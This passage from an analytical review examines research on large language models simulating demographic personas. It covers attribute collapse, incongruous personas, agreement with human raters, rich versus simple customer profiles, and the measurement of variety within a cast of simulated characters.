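Rennard and Xypolopoulos describe this total as an "identity budget" that each model allocates mostly to one attribute. The uneven split is better evidence of collapse than the total. A model's general error about everyone is as large as many of its errors for specific pairs, and both single-attribute errors include it in full. Even for a model that combined attributes perfectly, weights adding up to only about 1 would therefore reproduce the general error, but this would not explain why nearly all the weight falls on one attribute.

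Real groups become more distinctive as attributes combine, even though the attributes' effects are close to additive. After correction for noise, the groups' average squared distance from the population rose from 0.0082 with one attribute to 0.0147 with two and 0.0204 with three. From one attribute to three, that is a 2.5-fold increase in squared distance, or about 1.6-fold in ordinary distance.

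Simply adding the attributes' separate effects can produce this increase. Suppose one attribute shifts agreement with a statement by 5 points and another by 10. The squared distances are 25 and 100, which average 62.5. The combined group is 15 points from the population if both shifts are in the same direction and 5 points if they are in opposite directions, giving squared distances of 225 and 25. If both cases are equally common, the average is 125, twice the one-attribute average. With three attributes, it would be three times the one-attribute average. The observed increases, to 1.8 and 2.5 times, are slightly smaller.

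Other research on social groups has also found mostly additive patterns. *Socioeconomic differences in body mass index in Spain* found that the separate effects of the social categories accounted for 86% of the variation in body mass index between groups, though one group differed markedly from the sum of those effects.

Finding that attributes have additive effects on opinions doesn't refute intersectionality as a theory. Evans, Leckie and colleagues (2024) make the same point about health research in *A tutorial for conducting intersectional multilevel analysis of individual heterogeneity*. An experience unique to one group may not produce a measurable interaction in a particular health outcome.

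Inequality between groups can be large even when the effects of their attributes simply add up. Evans and colleagues illustrate their method with simulated health data for 384 groups, defined by sex, race, education, income and age. The attributes' separate effects account for 92% of the variation between groups in diabetes risk, yet the predicted rates range from 4.9% to 40.5%. They also warn that the data may not reveal real interactions in small groups, and that a good overall fit can hide a large interaction in a single group. Rennard and Xypolopoulos's average across thousands of combinations can hide one in the same way.

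### Are unusual combinations harder to simulate?

Some combinations of attributes are rare because one attribute makes the other less likely. *Evaluating Large Language Model Biases in Persona-Steered Generation* (Liu, Diab and Fried, 2024) calls personas with such combinations incongruous, for example a political liberal who supports higher military spending. Yet in a Pew survey, 44.5% of Americans who called themselves liberal or conservative held at least one of the ten beliefs most typical of the other side.

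The researchers built personas that each combined a demographic label with one of 60 stances on a related issue in politics, race or gender. They asked seven models from the Llama 2, Tulu 2 and GPT-3.5 families to write statements that each persona would agree with but others wouldn't. GPT-4 then judged whether each statement supported the assigned stance or its opposite. Its judgments closely matched those of human raters on a sample of 1,200 statements. The table gives the share of statements that supported the assigned stance.

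| Topic | Congruous personas | Incongruous personas |
|---|---|---|
| Politics | 92.5% | 75.9% |
| Race | 89.1% | 81.2% |
| Gender | 82.8% | 78.1% |

The average gap was 9.7 percentage points. When the models failed, they sometimes wrote what a typical member of the group would say, even though the prompt stated the opposite view. GPT-3.5 followed the assigned stance best and had almost no gap on race or gender, but its score on politics still fell from 100% to 83.5%. It also produced the least varied statements.

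Rennard and Xypolopoulos found no such penalty. They measured how unusual a combination is by dividing its real frequency by the frequency expected if the two attributes were unrelated, which gives 0.14 for Republican atheists. Raw errors were larger for unusual combinations because of noise in small human samples. After correction for this noise, typical profiles did very slightly worse than unusual ones, and among groups with at least 100 respondents there was no clear relationship between unusualness and error.

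They suggest that the same noise may have affected earlier reports of a penalty. That is unlikely to explain the result of Liu and colleagues, who scored each statement only on whether it supported the stance in the prompt, not against a small sample of real people. They did use human survey data to choose the stances, but the groups they compared, such as men and women or liberals and conservatives, were large.

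The two findings can both be right because the tests measured different abilities. Liu and colleagues stated an opinion and checked whether the model could maintain it when a group label suggested a different one. Rennard and Xypolopoulos gave only demographic facts and checked whether the model could predict the group's opinions. A model could fail the first test by relying on the stereotype of liberals and still make equally large errors for common and rare groups in the second. The studies also used different models, and those in the 2024 study were from 2023. Neither study covers people with the rarest profiles, because the Pew comparison required at least 20 respondents per profile.

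Liu and colleagues found that incongruous personas were less exaggerated than congruous ones, scoring 0.114 compared with 0.146 on an exaggeration score adapted from *CoMPosT*. They compared only statements that supported the assigned stance. Assigning an unexpected opinion can therefore make a portrayal less of a caricature when the model expresses that opinion, but it also makes the model more likely to express the wrong one.

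### Too much disagreement within a group

Rennard and Xypolopoulos also found that GPT-4o-mini's estimates for a group were more spread out across the answer options than real answers were, which seems to conflict with earlier evidence of flattening. They measured the spread with entropy, which is highest when every option is equally popular and zero when everyone chooses the same one. The model's entropy was 0.18 to 0.23 higher than people's, depending on the number of attributes. For a question with two options, an increase of about 0.2 would turn an 80–20 split into an even one. About half of the excess came from the model's overuse of "Refused".

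Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson found the opposite in free text, where members of a group sounded too much alike. Rennard and Xypolopoulos conclude that models flatten differences between groups, not within them. But their entropy result comes from asking one model to divide 1,000 people among the options, and a model that avoids extreme estimates can spread them widely even if it can't portray any of them. Answers were more concentrated when the researchers used role-play or read the probabilities directly, and in the study of prompt formats, Llama 3.3 70B often put nearly all its probability on one option. A model may therefore overstate disagreement when it estimates a group's opinions and still understate it when it plays the members one by one.

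## What happens to agreement with people as attributes are added

Rennard and Xypolopoulos found that accuracy on the American opinion surveys stayed roughly flat between one attribute and three, after allowing for sampling noise. Their profiles described groups and had at most three attributes. Other experiments use longer profiles, or compare the model's answer with the answer of the specific person described. The results of these other experiments range from clear losses to large gains, partly because they measure agreement in different ways.

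### Every combination of attributes

*Demographic Prompting at Scale* (Kamruzzaman, Das and Kim, 2026) tested every possible combination of attributes on five tasks. For four tasks, people had rated texts on five-point scales for toxicity, sentiment, politeness or offensiveness. For the fifth, people from 16 countries had described emotional events, and the model had to identify which of seven emotions each account was about. The datasets recorded between five and nine attributes for each person. The eight attributes in the toxicity data alone allow 255 combinations.

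The researchers used five small open models with 3 to 12 billion parameters. They asked each model how a person with the attributes in a profile would rate the text, or just asked for a rating when they gave no profile. Each score is an average over three wordings of the prompt.

They measured agreement on the four rating tasks with weighted kappa, which penalises large misses much more than small ones. If a person rates a comment 1 and the model rates it 2, the squared gap is 1, but if the model rates it 5, the squared gap is 16. Kappa compares the average squared gap with the one that would result from pairing the same ratings at random:

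weighted kappa = 1 − (average squared gap ÷ average squared gap with random pairing)

If the average squared gap is 1.4 and random pairing would give 2.0, kappa is 1 − 1.4/2.0, or 0.3. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

Profiles helped most with toxicity, where four of the five models improved with a well-chosen combination.

| | No profile | Best combination | All eight attributes |
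|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.230 | 0.271 (importance of religion) | 0.231 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.275 | 0.299 (LGBTQ status, race) | 0.258 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.157 | 0.294 (age, LGBTQ status, importance of religion) | 0.240 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.276 | 0.323 (LGBTQ status, political affiliation) | 0.271 |
| DeepSeek-R1 7B | 0.100 | none beat having no profile | 0.072 |

On politeness, four models agreed with people most when the prompt gave no profile. Adding any single attribute reduced Llama's kappa from 0.349 to between 0.237 and 0.282, and DeepSeek's from 0.244 to between 0.101 and 0.137. Only Gemma improved, from 0.372 to 0.411 when the prompt gave the rater's occupation. Results for offensiveness were similar, except that adding race raised Qwen's kappa from 0.205 to 0.256.

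The emotion labels have no natural order, so the researchers used plain accuracy for that task. Stating the person's age raised Mistral's accuracy from 48.3% to 61.1% and Qwen's from 60.3% to 64.1%. Gemma had the highest accuracy without a profile, 72.6%, and every profile lowered it. Field of study alone reduced it to 41.8%, but all seven attributes together reduced it only to 62.6%.

Some of these changes may have little to do with the attributes. Mistral gained from every single attribute on the emotion task, even though 79% of the entries in that dataset came from people aged 18 to 24, so age could hardly distinguish one person from another. On politeness, DeepSeek lost about the same amount whichever attribute the prompt included. Adding any attribute also changed the question, from asking for a rating to asking how someone else would rate the text. A prompt asking how "a person" would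 rate it, with no attributes, would have separated the effect of this rewording from the effect of the attributes, but the study doesn't include one.

### Is there a threshold?

Kamruzzaman and colleagues conclude that agreement peaks with one to three attributes and declines with the full set. However, their curves show the best combination at each size, and eight attributes can form 28 pairs, 56 triples and 70 sets of four, but only one full set. The highest of 56 scores will usually be higher than a single score by chance, so the best triple could beat the full set even if adding attributes had no effect on agreement.

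Selection isn't the whole explanation, because it favours sets of four most, yet the four models that improved on toxicity peaked at one, two or three attributes. For Gemma, the "importance of religion" attribute alone beat every larger combination, which suggests that a useful attribute can lose some of its effect when others are added. But the drop from the best triple to the full set doesn't show that eight attributes are too many, because the best triple was picked from many and there is only one full set.

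A fairer test compares the full set of attributes with the average single attribute, since neither is chosen for scoring well. The table shows this comparison using the published scores, averaged over the five models.

| | No profile | Average single attribute | All attributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity (kappa) | 0.208 | 0.199 | 0.214 |
| Sentiment (kappa) | 0.351 | 0.333 | 0.296 |
| Politeness (kappa) | 0.370 | 0.304 | 0.298 |
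| Offensiveness (kappa) | 0.197 | 0.163 | 0.161 |
| Emotion (accuracy) | 54.6% | 50.5% | 54.1% |

The results show no general limit at three attributes. Agreement with people clearly fell between one attribute and the full set only on sentiment, where it fell in all five models. On toxicity, agreement was higher with the full set than with the average single attribute in every model. On politeness and offensiveness, most of the loss came with the first attribute, and adding the rest made little difference.

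Some individual results are also exceptions. DeepSeek's best score for sentiment came from a combination of five attributes, with a kappa of 0.291 compared with 0.265 with no profile. Llama's best results for emotion came from combinations of four and five attributes.

Comparing the full set of attributes with no profile avoids the bias of picking a winner, because there is only one prompt of each kind. On the four rating tasks, the full set was significantly worse than no profile in 12 of 20 combinations of model and task, and significantly better in two (Qwen on toxicity and Gemma on politeness). Giving these models everything known about a rater was therefore more likely to reduce agreement with that rater than to improve it, although the change in the question may account for part of the loss.

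The study doesn't report how well people agreed with one another on the same texts, so it is unclear how much room for improvement there was. All five models are also small, and larger ones may use a long profile better.

### Why some attributes help and others don't

Kamruzzaman and colleagues found no clear link between how strongly an attribute predicts people's ratings and how much agreement it produces when used alone in a prompt. They ranked the attributes on both measures and calculated a correlation for each of the 25 combinations of model and task. None was statistically significant. With only five to nine attributes per task, these correlations could easily miss a real relationship, but their direction was also inconsistent.

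The researchers propose that directional coherence also matters, meaning the extent to which subgroups within an attribute react to the same words in the same way. Gender would be coherent for "trash" and "haha" if "trash" made both women and men more likely to call a comment toxic and "haha" made both less likely to. It would be incoherent if women read "trash" as an insult and men read it as friendly banter, while another word had the reverse effect.

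To measure coherence, the researchers trained a simple classifier that could weight each word differently for each subgroup. They then correlated the subgroups' weights for the 200 most influential words, on a scale from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones. For toxicity, the correlation was 0.25 for race and 0.21 for LGBTQ status, and both attributes appear in some of the best combinations. For sentiment, the correlation for gender was −0.63, which the researchers give as the reason prompts mentioning gender didn't help much.

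Each persona prompt describes one rater, so a model told that the rater is a woman doesn't also have to match the men. This counts against the argument that a single prompt can't satisfy subgroups with opposed reactions. Stating the rater's gender also helps only if women and men react differently to some words.

The measure may also make groups look more opposed than they are. For each word, the classifier has a shared weight and an adjustment for each subgroup, and the researchers compared only the adjustments. Suppose "trash" has a shared weight of 3 and adjustments of +1 for women and −1 for men. The total weights are 4 and 2, so the word signals toxicity to both groups, but the adjustments have opposite signs. Consistent with this, every attribute with two main subgroups (gender, parenthood and Hispanic origin) scored below zero on every task that included it.

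Coherence didn't reliably predict the results either. On toxicity, the importance of religion had a coherence of almost zero, yet it was the best attribute for Gemma. On sentiment, gender was the most opposed attribute but reduced Gemma's agreement with people the least. On the emotion task, field of study was more coherent than age but reduced Gemma's agreement far more. Kamruzzaman and colleagues acknowledge that coherence doesn't determine which attributes a given model can use, and they don't present it as a confirmed cause.

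### Rich customer profiles and two plain facts

Bhattacharyya and Singla compared short and rich profiles on two marketing tasks. Their models predicted whether social media posts by fashion, airline and technology brands would get high or low engagement, and whether marketing emails would get many or few clicks. A group of personas judged each post or email, and the researchers averaged the personas' predictions.

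Some personas consisted of only an age and gender. Others were detailed descriptions of a company's ideal customers, which either GPT-5.2 generated with web search or were based on profiles that experts had defined for each brand. One persona for the computer maker ASUS was Noah Kim, a 31-year-old management consultant in Singapore who cares about portability, keyboard comfort and battery life.

| | Fashion | Airlines | Technology | Average for posts | Emails |
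|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No persona | 48.88% | 51.20% | 49.56% | 49.88% | 50.00% |
| Age and gender | 61.24% | 62.20% | 61.95% | 61.80% | 70.00% |
| Generated customer profiles | 50.55% | 53.98% | 53.46% | 52.66% | 58.57% |
| Expert-defined brand profiles | 51.49% | 47.28% | 53.46% | 50.74% | not tested |

The simple personas scored highest in every column, while the brand profiles did barely better than no persona. Even 61.80% is a modest score when there are only two possible answers.

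The rich profiles describe different people from the age and gender personas, so the result doesn't show that adding facts to a persona makes it worse. One of the personas for the jeweller Bulgari is a gallery owner in Seoul who buys high jewellery in private salons. She may be a convincing customer, but her preferences may be a poor predictor of which of the brand's posts will attract ordinary social media users. A set of personas covering both genders and several age groups could represent that audience better, even if it says little about each person. Isolating the effect of detail would have required adding facts to the age and gender personas.

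They tested the effect of length separately by describing the same attributes in 12 to 2,050 tokens (words or parts of words). Accuracy on social media posts ranged from 53.8% to 63.7% with no steady trend, and a 15-token version tied for best with one of 1,570 tokens. In another test, they added 1,200 to 1,500 tokens to personas answering moral dilemmas. The added text did not turn good matches with people into poor ones, or poor ones into good ones. Extra prose about the same facts therefore doesn't explain why the customer profiles failed and wouldn't fix them.

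### Do models separate the groups that disagree?

A model can be inaccurate about every group and still predict correctly which groups differ most. Bhattacharyya and Singla tested this with human data on political opinions, moral dilemmas about self-driving cars and the appeal of websites. They defined subgroups by up to four attributes, measured how much each pair of subgroups disagreed, and selected the pairs that disagreed most. Models then played both subgroups in each pair.

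The researchers calculated the correlation between the human disagreement and the distance between the two personas' answers. A strong positive correlation would mean the pairs furthest apart among people were also the furthest apart in the simulation. The highest correlation was 0.30, from the base model Qwen3-8B on political opinions. On websites, GPT-4o's correlation was −0.37, so it tended to give more similar answers for pairs of groups that disagreed more. Of the 16 correlations, 11 were negative.

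Two features of the design could have weakened the correlations. The test included only pairs with strong disagreement, and this narrow range makes a correlation harder to detect. Subgroups defined by four attributes can also be small, so some pairs may have ranked high in disagreement because of sampling noise. The reported analysis doesn't correct for this noise. Even so, a model that represented these groups well should have produced more than a few weak positive correlations.

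The results also depended on which attributes the researchers combined, even when the number stayed the same. In a search for combinations that preserved human differences, education with gender did well on political opinions for Qwen3-8B, while politics with income did badly. Including politics didn't always hurt, since the larger Qwen model did well on moral dilemmas with gender and politics, though badly with politics and religion. As with the toxicity results, the best combinations from such a search need testing on new data before anyone can rely on them.

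### The case for more detail

*Scaling Law in LLM Simulated Personality* reaches the opposite conclusion about detail. Its researchers gave DeepSeek-V3 a 120-question personality test that measures five traits: neuroticism (a tendency towards worry and negative emotion), extraversion, openness, agreeableness and conscientiousness. Among real people, average scores on these traits change with age in similar ways across populations. The researchers plotted each trait's average score by age for the simulated people and measured how far the curves were from those of real people.

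They did this under four conditions, each with 600 profiles:

- For generated profiles, the researchers drew basic facts such as age and occupation from census data, and the model filled in the rest of the person's life.
- The second condition used the same profiles but told the model to answer honestly and not try to appear perfect.
- For novel-style profiles, the model wrote as a novelist, giving each character memories, fears and relationships in at least 2,000 words.
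- The last condition used fictional characters created by human authors, with profiles taken from the open database Wikidata.

The table shows the distance from the human curves, where lower is better. The overall distance is the square root of the sum of the five squared distances.

| | Generated | Generated, honest answers | Novel-style | Fictional characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuroticism | 32.23 | 26.50 | 9.98 | 4.85 |
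| Extraversion | 21.05 | 24.39 | 30.80 | 13.77 |
| Openness | 28.74 | 30.80 | 11.92 | 11.07 |
| Agreeableness | 34.48 | 29.16 | 27.55 | 13.23 |
| Conscientiousness | 37.92 | 30.50 | 25.95 | 7.28 |
| Overall | 70.25 | 63.45 | 51.21 | 23.75 |

The overall distance fell by two thirds. The researchers attribute this to more detailed and realistic profiles and call it a scaling law. They argue that a detailed profile leaves less room for the model's own tendencies. With the ordinary generated profiles, the simulated people were too agreeable, conscientious and calm, probably because developers train models to be pleasant and helpful. Including fears and bad memories in a profile can shift the model's answers away from these traits.

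A second experiment tested whether detail makes individual characters more consistent. The researchers took five generated profiles and cut each down to a sentence or so, such as "You are a 23-year-old woman." The model took the personality test 300 times with each version. In all five cases, the results varied less with the full profile.

Detail also made some characters easier to tell apart. A program sorted the results for each pair of characters into two groups, without labels showing which character each result came from. A score of about 0 meant the sorting was no better than chance, and 1 meant it was perfect. For the 23-year-old woman and a 21-year-old woman, the score rose from 0.08 with the short profiles to 0.92 with the full ones. The other pairs already scored at least 0.95 with the short profiles, so the extra detail mattered mainly for characters who would otherwise have been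 nearly identical.

These are advantages for anyone who wants a distinct and stable character. But none of the five characters corresponds to a real person, so the experiment can't show that their personalities are accurate. High consistency can be a sign that the profile determines too much of the character, since real people who fit the same profile vary.

The four conditions also aren't ordered by how much detail they include. The second changes only the instructions for answering, and the fourth switches to fictional characters, who aren't a representative sample of any population. Extraversion moved further from the human curve in the second and third conditions, despite the overall improvement. The study used a single model, and none of its steps adds one attribute while keeping everything else the same.

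### How an average improves while its parts get worse

The personality study and the experiments on raters can both be right because they measure different things. A curve by age averages everyone of that age, so it can move closer to the human curve even if the model gives the wrong personality to women and men, or to engineers and nurses. The invented figures below show average worry scores for 30-year-olds, half of them nurses and half engineers.

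| | Nurses | Engineers | All 30-year-olds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 60 | 40 | 50 |
| Short profiles | 40 | 30 | 35 |
| Detailed profiles | 40 | 60 | 50 |

With short profiles, the model understates worry by 20 points for one occupation and 10 for the other, so the overall average is 15 points too low. With detailed profiles, the average is exactly right, but the model is off by 20 points for both occupations and reverses which group worries more. A study that looked only at age would find no error.

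This is only an illustration. The personality study doesn't show that anything like it happened, but can't rule it out either, because it compares the model with people only by age. Making the simulated population more anxious and less agreeable would correct a general bias and bring the curves closer together, no matter which characters changed. Weighted kappa is stricter because it compares the model's rating of each text with the rating from the person described, so giving the right mix of ratings to the wrong people would not count as agreement.

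The right measure depends on the purpose. A game designer who wants a town full of believable characters may need only a realistic mix of personalities, but a researcher who wants to know how older Black women feel about a policy needs personas with that combination of attributes to answer as those women would.

### Combined personas and the people they describe

Yang and colleagues' 12 personas, which hardly changed the models' overall scores, also allow a direct test of combined attributes. Each persona had an age of 25 or 45, a gender and one of three ethnicities (African American, Hispanic or Caucasian). The researchers compared the models' answers with labels from six groups of human annotators, defined by ethnicity and by whether they were younger than 36 or older than 38. The annotators had answered 500 commonsense questions and judged the sentiment of 263 sentences from film reviews.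 Both the annotators and the models also marked the words that justified their answers.

None of the three models showed a statistically significant improvement in agreement with a group of annotators when given a persona describing that group, in either the labels or the choice of words. For example, a model playing a 45-year-old African American man did not match older African American annotators significantly better than the same model with no persona. On film reviews, Qwen3-32B's score fell by 9.2% when it played a young Black woman. The persona that best matched a group of annotators was often not the one describing that group.

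The personas gave nearly the same answers, so they had little chance of matching different groups. Agreement among the 12 personas' labels ranged from 0.84 to 0.98 (1 is perfect agreement), depending on the model and task. Adding three attributes also didn't correct the models' uneven accuracy. With or without personas, they generally matched the labels of older African American and older White annotators best.

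Film reviews left little room for improvement because all three models already scored above 95 out of 100 without a persona. The commonsense questions left more room, with accuracy of about 70%, but on average the personas didn't improve it either. The annotator groups weren't divided by gender, so the study can't show whether the models got that part of the combination right. It also didn't test one-attribute personas on these two tasks, so it provides evidence that combined personas failed to help, but not that they did worse than simpler ones.

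### Choosing attributes by relevance

Most of these experiments use whatever attributes the dataset records. Age and ethnicity may have little bearing on whether a film review sounds positive, so adding them may lengthen the prompt without giving the model much useful information. In *MetaPersona*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2026) instead start with the question and look for attributes that research has linked to it.

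They built a database of 11,638 studies of people, drawn from psychology, economics and other social sciences. GPT-5.2 read each title and abstract and recorded which characteristics the study linked, and in which direction. For each new task, the system finds the 20 most relevant studies and merges their findings into a network that leads from demographic facts to psychological characteristics, and from those to the outcome the researcher wants to simulate. When the outcome is belief in false news, one of the psychological characteristics is cognitive reflection, the tendency to question a first intuition, which earlier research had linked to how easily people are misled.

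The system scores each psychological characteristic by adding the number of findings that link it to demographics and the number that link it to the outcome, and typically keeps the top three. It then takes demographic profiles from a census or survey and draws a value of each characteristic for every persona, using the relationships in the literature. For example, if studies suggest that cognitive reflection rises with education, graduates will tend to receive higher values, but not all of them will.

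Ye and colleagues tested the method on GPT-5.2, Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2. The models had to tell real headlines from fake ones, give an opinion on whether governments should reduce income differences, and describe attitudes to AI tools. The study compared the method with demographics alone, demographics plus characteristics chosen by a model, and a generated life story. The method did well on headlines and AI tools. Results on income differences were mixed, and the simpler methods sometimes did better.

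The comparison with characteristics chosen by a model is the most useful one here. In the researchers' example for the headline task, both methods add three characteristics, so they differ in which ones they add and how they assign the values, not in how many they add. Researching which characteristics are relevant can therefore help more than adding a few more demographic facts, at least on some questions.

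The grounding in research is looser than the size of the database suggests. Most abstracts don't report the strength of a relationship or how a characteristic varies in the population, so GPT-5.2 often supplied its own estimate. The ranking counts findings regardless of their strength, which favours frequently studied characteristics. A characteristic with many links to demographics could even score well with few links to the outcome.

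The drawn values also add no information about any particular person. If the system gives a 40-year-old graduate a high score for cognitive reflection, it has drawn that score from a range considered plausible for people like her, and her real score may be quite different. Drawing scores this way can make a simulated group vary more realistically, but matching her own answers would require measuring her cognitive reflection.

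## How varied a cast of many-attribute characters is

A simulated population needs variety as well as believable members. Suppose a model plays the 62-year-old Nigerian engineer, a Norwegian bus driver and a Brazilian student, and someone asks each what to do about a noisy neighbour. If all three suggest a calm chat over coffee, each answer seems plausible to a reader checking one character at a time. But if the whole cast gives that advice, the population is unrealistic, because some real people would shout, call the police or buy earplugs.

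Xiao and colleagues call this loss of variety persona collapse, in which characters with different profiles become similar. It differs from flattening, which makes members of the same group too similar. Attribute collapse can contribute to persona collapse, because two characters will answer alike if the attributes that distinguish them don't affect the model's output.

To measure persona collapse, the researchers drew 2,000 random combinations of 26 attributes, including country, political ideology, hobbies, medical history and personality traits. They removed 856 incomplete or impossible profiles, such as a five-year-old accountant, but kept merely unusual ones. Eight models, four general-purpose and four with extra training for role-play, then played the remaining 1,144 characters. Each character took a 44-question personality test, judged 131 moral dilemmas and wrote three self-introductions.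 The study has human answers only for the personality test, from 2,058 Americans who answered as themselves.

### Coverage, uniformity and complexity

A completed personality test is a list of 44 numbers from 1 to 5, which can be treated as a point in 44-dimensional space. Similar answers give nearby points. The researchers used three measures to compare each model's set of points with the set from people.

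Coverage is the share of people in the human sample who have at least one character in their neighbourhood. A person's neighbourhood extends to their k-th nearest human neighbour, where k is fixed.

coverage = people with at least one character in their neighbourhood ÷ all people in the sample

The measure comes from *Reliable Fidelity and Diversity Metrics for Generative Models* (2020), which builds the neighbourhoods around real samples because these contain fewer outliers than generated ones. In an invented example, five people score 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 on a single scale, and each neighbourhood extends one point in both directions. A model's characters all score between 2.9 and 3.1. They fall within the neighbourhoods of the people who scored 2, 3 and 4, so coverage is 3/5, or 0.6. Adding a thousand more characters in the same range wouldn't change the coverage.

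Uniformity is how evenly the characters spread across the region they occupy. The researchers measured the distance from random points in that region to the nearest character, and from a sample of characters to the nearest other character. The score, called the Hopkins statistic, is the total of the first set of distances divided by the total of both sets. If the characters are scattered at random, the two totals are similar and the score is about 0.5. If the characters form tight clumps, most random points land in the empty space between clumps, so the first total is larger. When it is three times the second, the score is 3/4, or 0.75. Very regular spacing, like that of trees in an orchard, brings the score closer to 0.

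Complexity is the number of independent ways in which similar characters differ. Doubling the distance from a point roughly doubles the number of neighbours within reach on a line, quadruples it on a flat sheet and multiplies it by eight in a solid. The researchers used this rate of growth to estimate how many dimensions the characters' answers vary in. Coverage can be high even when the answers vary in only one dimension, because a line can wind through most of the human cloud. In the researchers' illustration, one such line has a coverage of 0.89.

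### Why one score misleads

The table shows the results for the personality test. The last four models are the ones with role-play training.

| | Coverage | Uniformity (0.5 is natural scatter) | Complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1.00 | 0.57 | 14.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.47 | 0.69 | 5.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.80 | 0.71 | 7.3 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.44 | 0.68 | 5.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.64 | 0.70 | 5.1 |
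| CoSER-Llama-8B | 0.16 | 0.91 | 4.6 |
| CoSER-Qwen-32B | 0.56 | 0.72 | 4.6 |
| HER-32B | 0.38 | 0.65 | 6.8 |
| MiniMax-M2-Her | 0.06 | 0.50 | 22.3 |

People score 1.00 for coverage because the calculation compares them with themselves. A second sample of Americans would probably miss some neighbourhoods too.

MiniMax-M2-Her's characters reach only 6% of the human neighbourhoods, although the model looks best on uniformity and complexity. Its characters have a natural scatter and differ in even more ways than people do. The low coverage may be because many of its answers are close to random. The model used the five answer options almost equally often, and its answers followed the personality in the profile only loosely. A character who answers at random might claim to be talkative on one question and quiet on the next, which few real people do.

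Qwen3-4B has the opposite problem. It has the best coverage of any model, but only half the complexity of the human answers and more clumping. Its characters span most of the range of human answers, but they differ from their neighbours in too few ways.

The ranking of models also depends on the task. On the personality test, CoSER-Llama-8B chose the middle option 84% of the time, yet it used the widest range of answers of any model on the moral dilemmas. Qwen3-4B used the narrowest range on the dilemmas, and all 1,144 of its characters gave the same answer on 17 of the 131.

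When the researchers increased the cast from 50 to 1,100 characters, the models' coverage and complexity rose only slightly and stayed well below the human level.

The comparison has a weakness, because the characters live in several countries and have randomly combined traits, while the human sample is American. Xiao and colleagues argue that their results understate the collapse, since a worldwide sample would be even harder to cover. But even a perfect simulation of such an unusual cast might miss part of the range of American answers. A further test makes this explanation less likely for one model. When Qwen3-32B played the 2,058 Americans themselves, its answers formed separate clusters on a two-dimensional map, while the real answers were spread evenly. The study didn't test any GPT, Claude or Gemini models.

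### Faithful characters and exaggerated traits

Each profile set five personality traits, such as extraversion, to low, neutral or high. The researchers defined fidelity as the rank correlation between the assigned level and the character's test score. A fidelity of 0 means the two are unrelated, and higher values mean the scores follow the assigned levels more closely. Five of the eight models had a fidelity above 0.9.

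The researchers also measured the gap between high and low characters with Cohen's d, which expresses the difference between two groups relative to the variation within them:

d = (average of the high group − average of the low group) ÷ standard deviation within the groups

If one group averages 3.5 for extraversion and another 3.1, with a standard deviation of 0.8 within each, d is 0.5. Between groups of real people, d on these traits is usually 0.1 to 0.5. In the five most faithful models, d averaged between 7.7 and 13.7 across the traits.

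Qwen3-32B's d of 13.7 requires a wide gap between the two groups and very little variety within each. Scores run from 1 to 5, so the groups' averages can't be more than 4 points apart, and the standard deviation among characters with the same assigned level must typically be below 0.3 points. The model's extraverts are very extraverted, and to nearly the same degree.

However, differences between natural groups such as women and men are a poor benchmark here. Those groups aren't selected for their extraversion, but the profiles sort characters by the same trait that the test then measures. Sorting real people this way would also produce a large d. If scores follow a bell curve, d is about 4 between the top and bottom thirds of the population, and about 8.5 between the top and bottom tenths. Qwen3-4B and CoSER-Llama-8B, at 4.2 and 4.1, are about as polarised as people sorted into thirds. The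 five most faithful models are more polarised than that, but the profiles don't specify how extreme a "high" level should be, so it's unclear how much of their gap is exaggeration.

The trade-off between fidelity and exaggeration is also partly built into the measures. If a third of the characters are assigned each level and few scores tie, the highest possible fidelity is about 0.94, which Qwen3-32B achieved. A model can reach this only if practically every high character outscores every neutral one and practically every neutral character outscores every low one. Among real people, someone considered outgoing may well score lower on a test than someone considered average, and a model that reproduced this overlap would have lower fidelity.

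Lower fidelity doesn't guarantee a more human cast, though. MiniMax-M2-Her had the lowest fidelity, at 0.41, and a d of only 1.1, but it also had the worst coverage.

### Moral answers that hardly depend on politics

The 131 moral dilemmas come from an earlier study, *Synthetic Socratic Debates* (Liu, Song and colleagues, 2025). They are everyday quarrels from an online forum, chosen because human readers disagreed about who was at fault. Characters used a five-point scale to rate whether the person who wrote the post or the other people were in the wrong.

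In the study by Xiao and colleagues, political ideology explained between 0.2% and 0.5% of the variation in each model's ratings. With four political categories and 1,144 characters, chance alone would produce about 0.3%. A left-wing and a right-wing character therefore disagreed hardly any more than two characters with the same politics. The models flattened political differences in these ratings, but Chen and colleagues found that models greatly exaggerated the influence of politics on views about gender roles.

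*Synthetic Socratic Debates* seems to contradict this result. It gave 500 personas with six attributes to four models, and ideology and personality influenced their moral judgments most. In GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 4 Maverick, libertarian-left personas blamed the author least and authoritarian-right personas blamed the author most. But the study tested whether the groups' averages differed significantly, not how much of the variation ideology explains. With hundreds of personas and 131 dilemmas, even a small difference can be statistically significant. GPT-4o's ratings had a standard deviation of about 1.2 points. If two equally large groups differed by 0.2 points on average, group membership would explain only 0.7% of that variation. The two studies also used different models.

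The instructions may also have reduced the differences. Xiao and colleagues told the characters to judge as "an impartial, third-person observer", just as the simulated fact-checkers had to be objective. Liu and colleagues found that a personal stake in the quarrel changed the ratings considerably. On a scale from 1 (the author is to blame) to 5 (the others are to blame), GPT-4o's personas gave average ratings of 2.72 as outsiders, 3.30 as the author and 1.82 as the author's opponent.

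The forum data don't include the politics of the people who judged these quarrels, so it is unclear how much politics should matter. Real conservatives and liberals may largely agree on questions such as who should apologise in a dispute between flatmates.

### Which attributes appear in self-introductions

The self-introductions show which parts of a long profile a model includes when it can choose. Averaged over the eight models, 89% of introductions included the character's gender, 86% the country and 57% the politics, but only 30% included the age and 23% the social class. Class appeared in at most 42% of any model's introductions.

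These figures come from keyword searches, which can count words that don't state an identity. Xiao and colleagues point out that "school" counts as a reference to age and "modest" as a reference to class, so the low rates for those attributes may still be too high. Under the gender lists, a man who mentions his father or brother counts as having stated his gender, as does a nonbinary character who uses "their" about anyone. The searches also miss indirect signs of class, such as a job or a neighbourhood.

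The study has no human introductions for comparison. Real people seldom state their social class to someone they have just met, so a character who leaves it out can be realistic, especially if the character's work and worries reflect it. But a cast whose introductions usually give gender and nationality and seldom hint at money would still seem less varied than its profiles.

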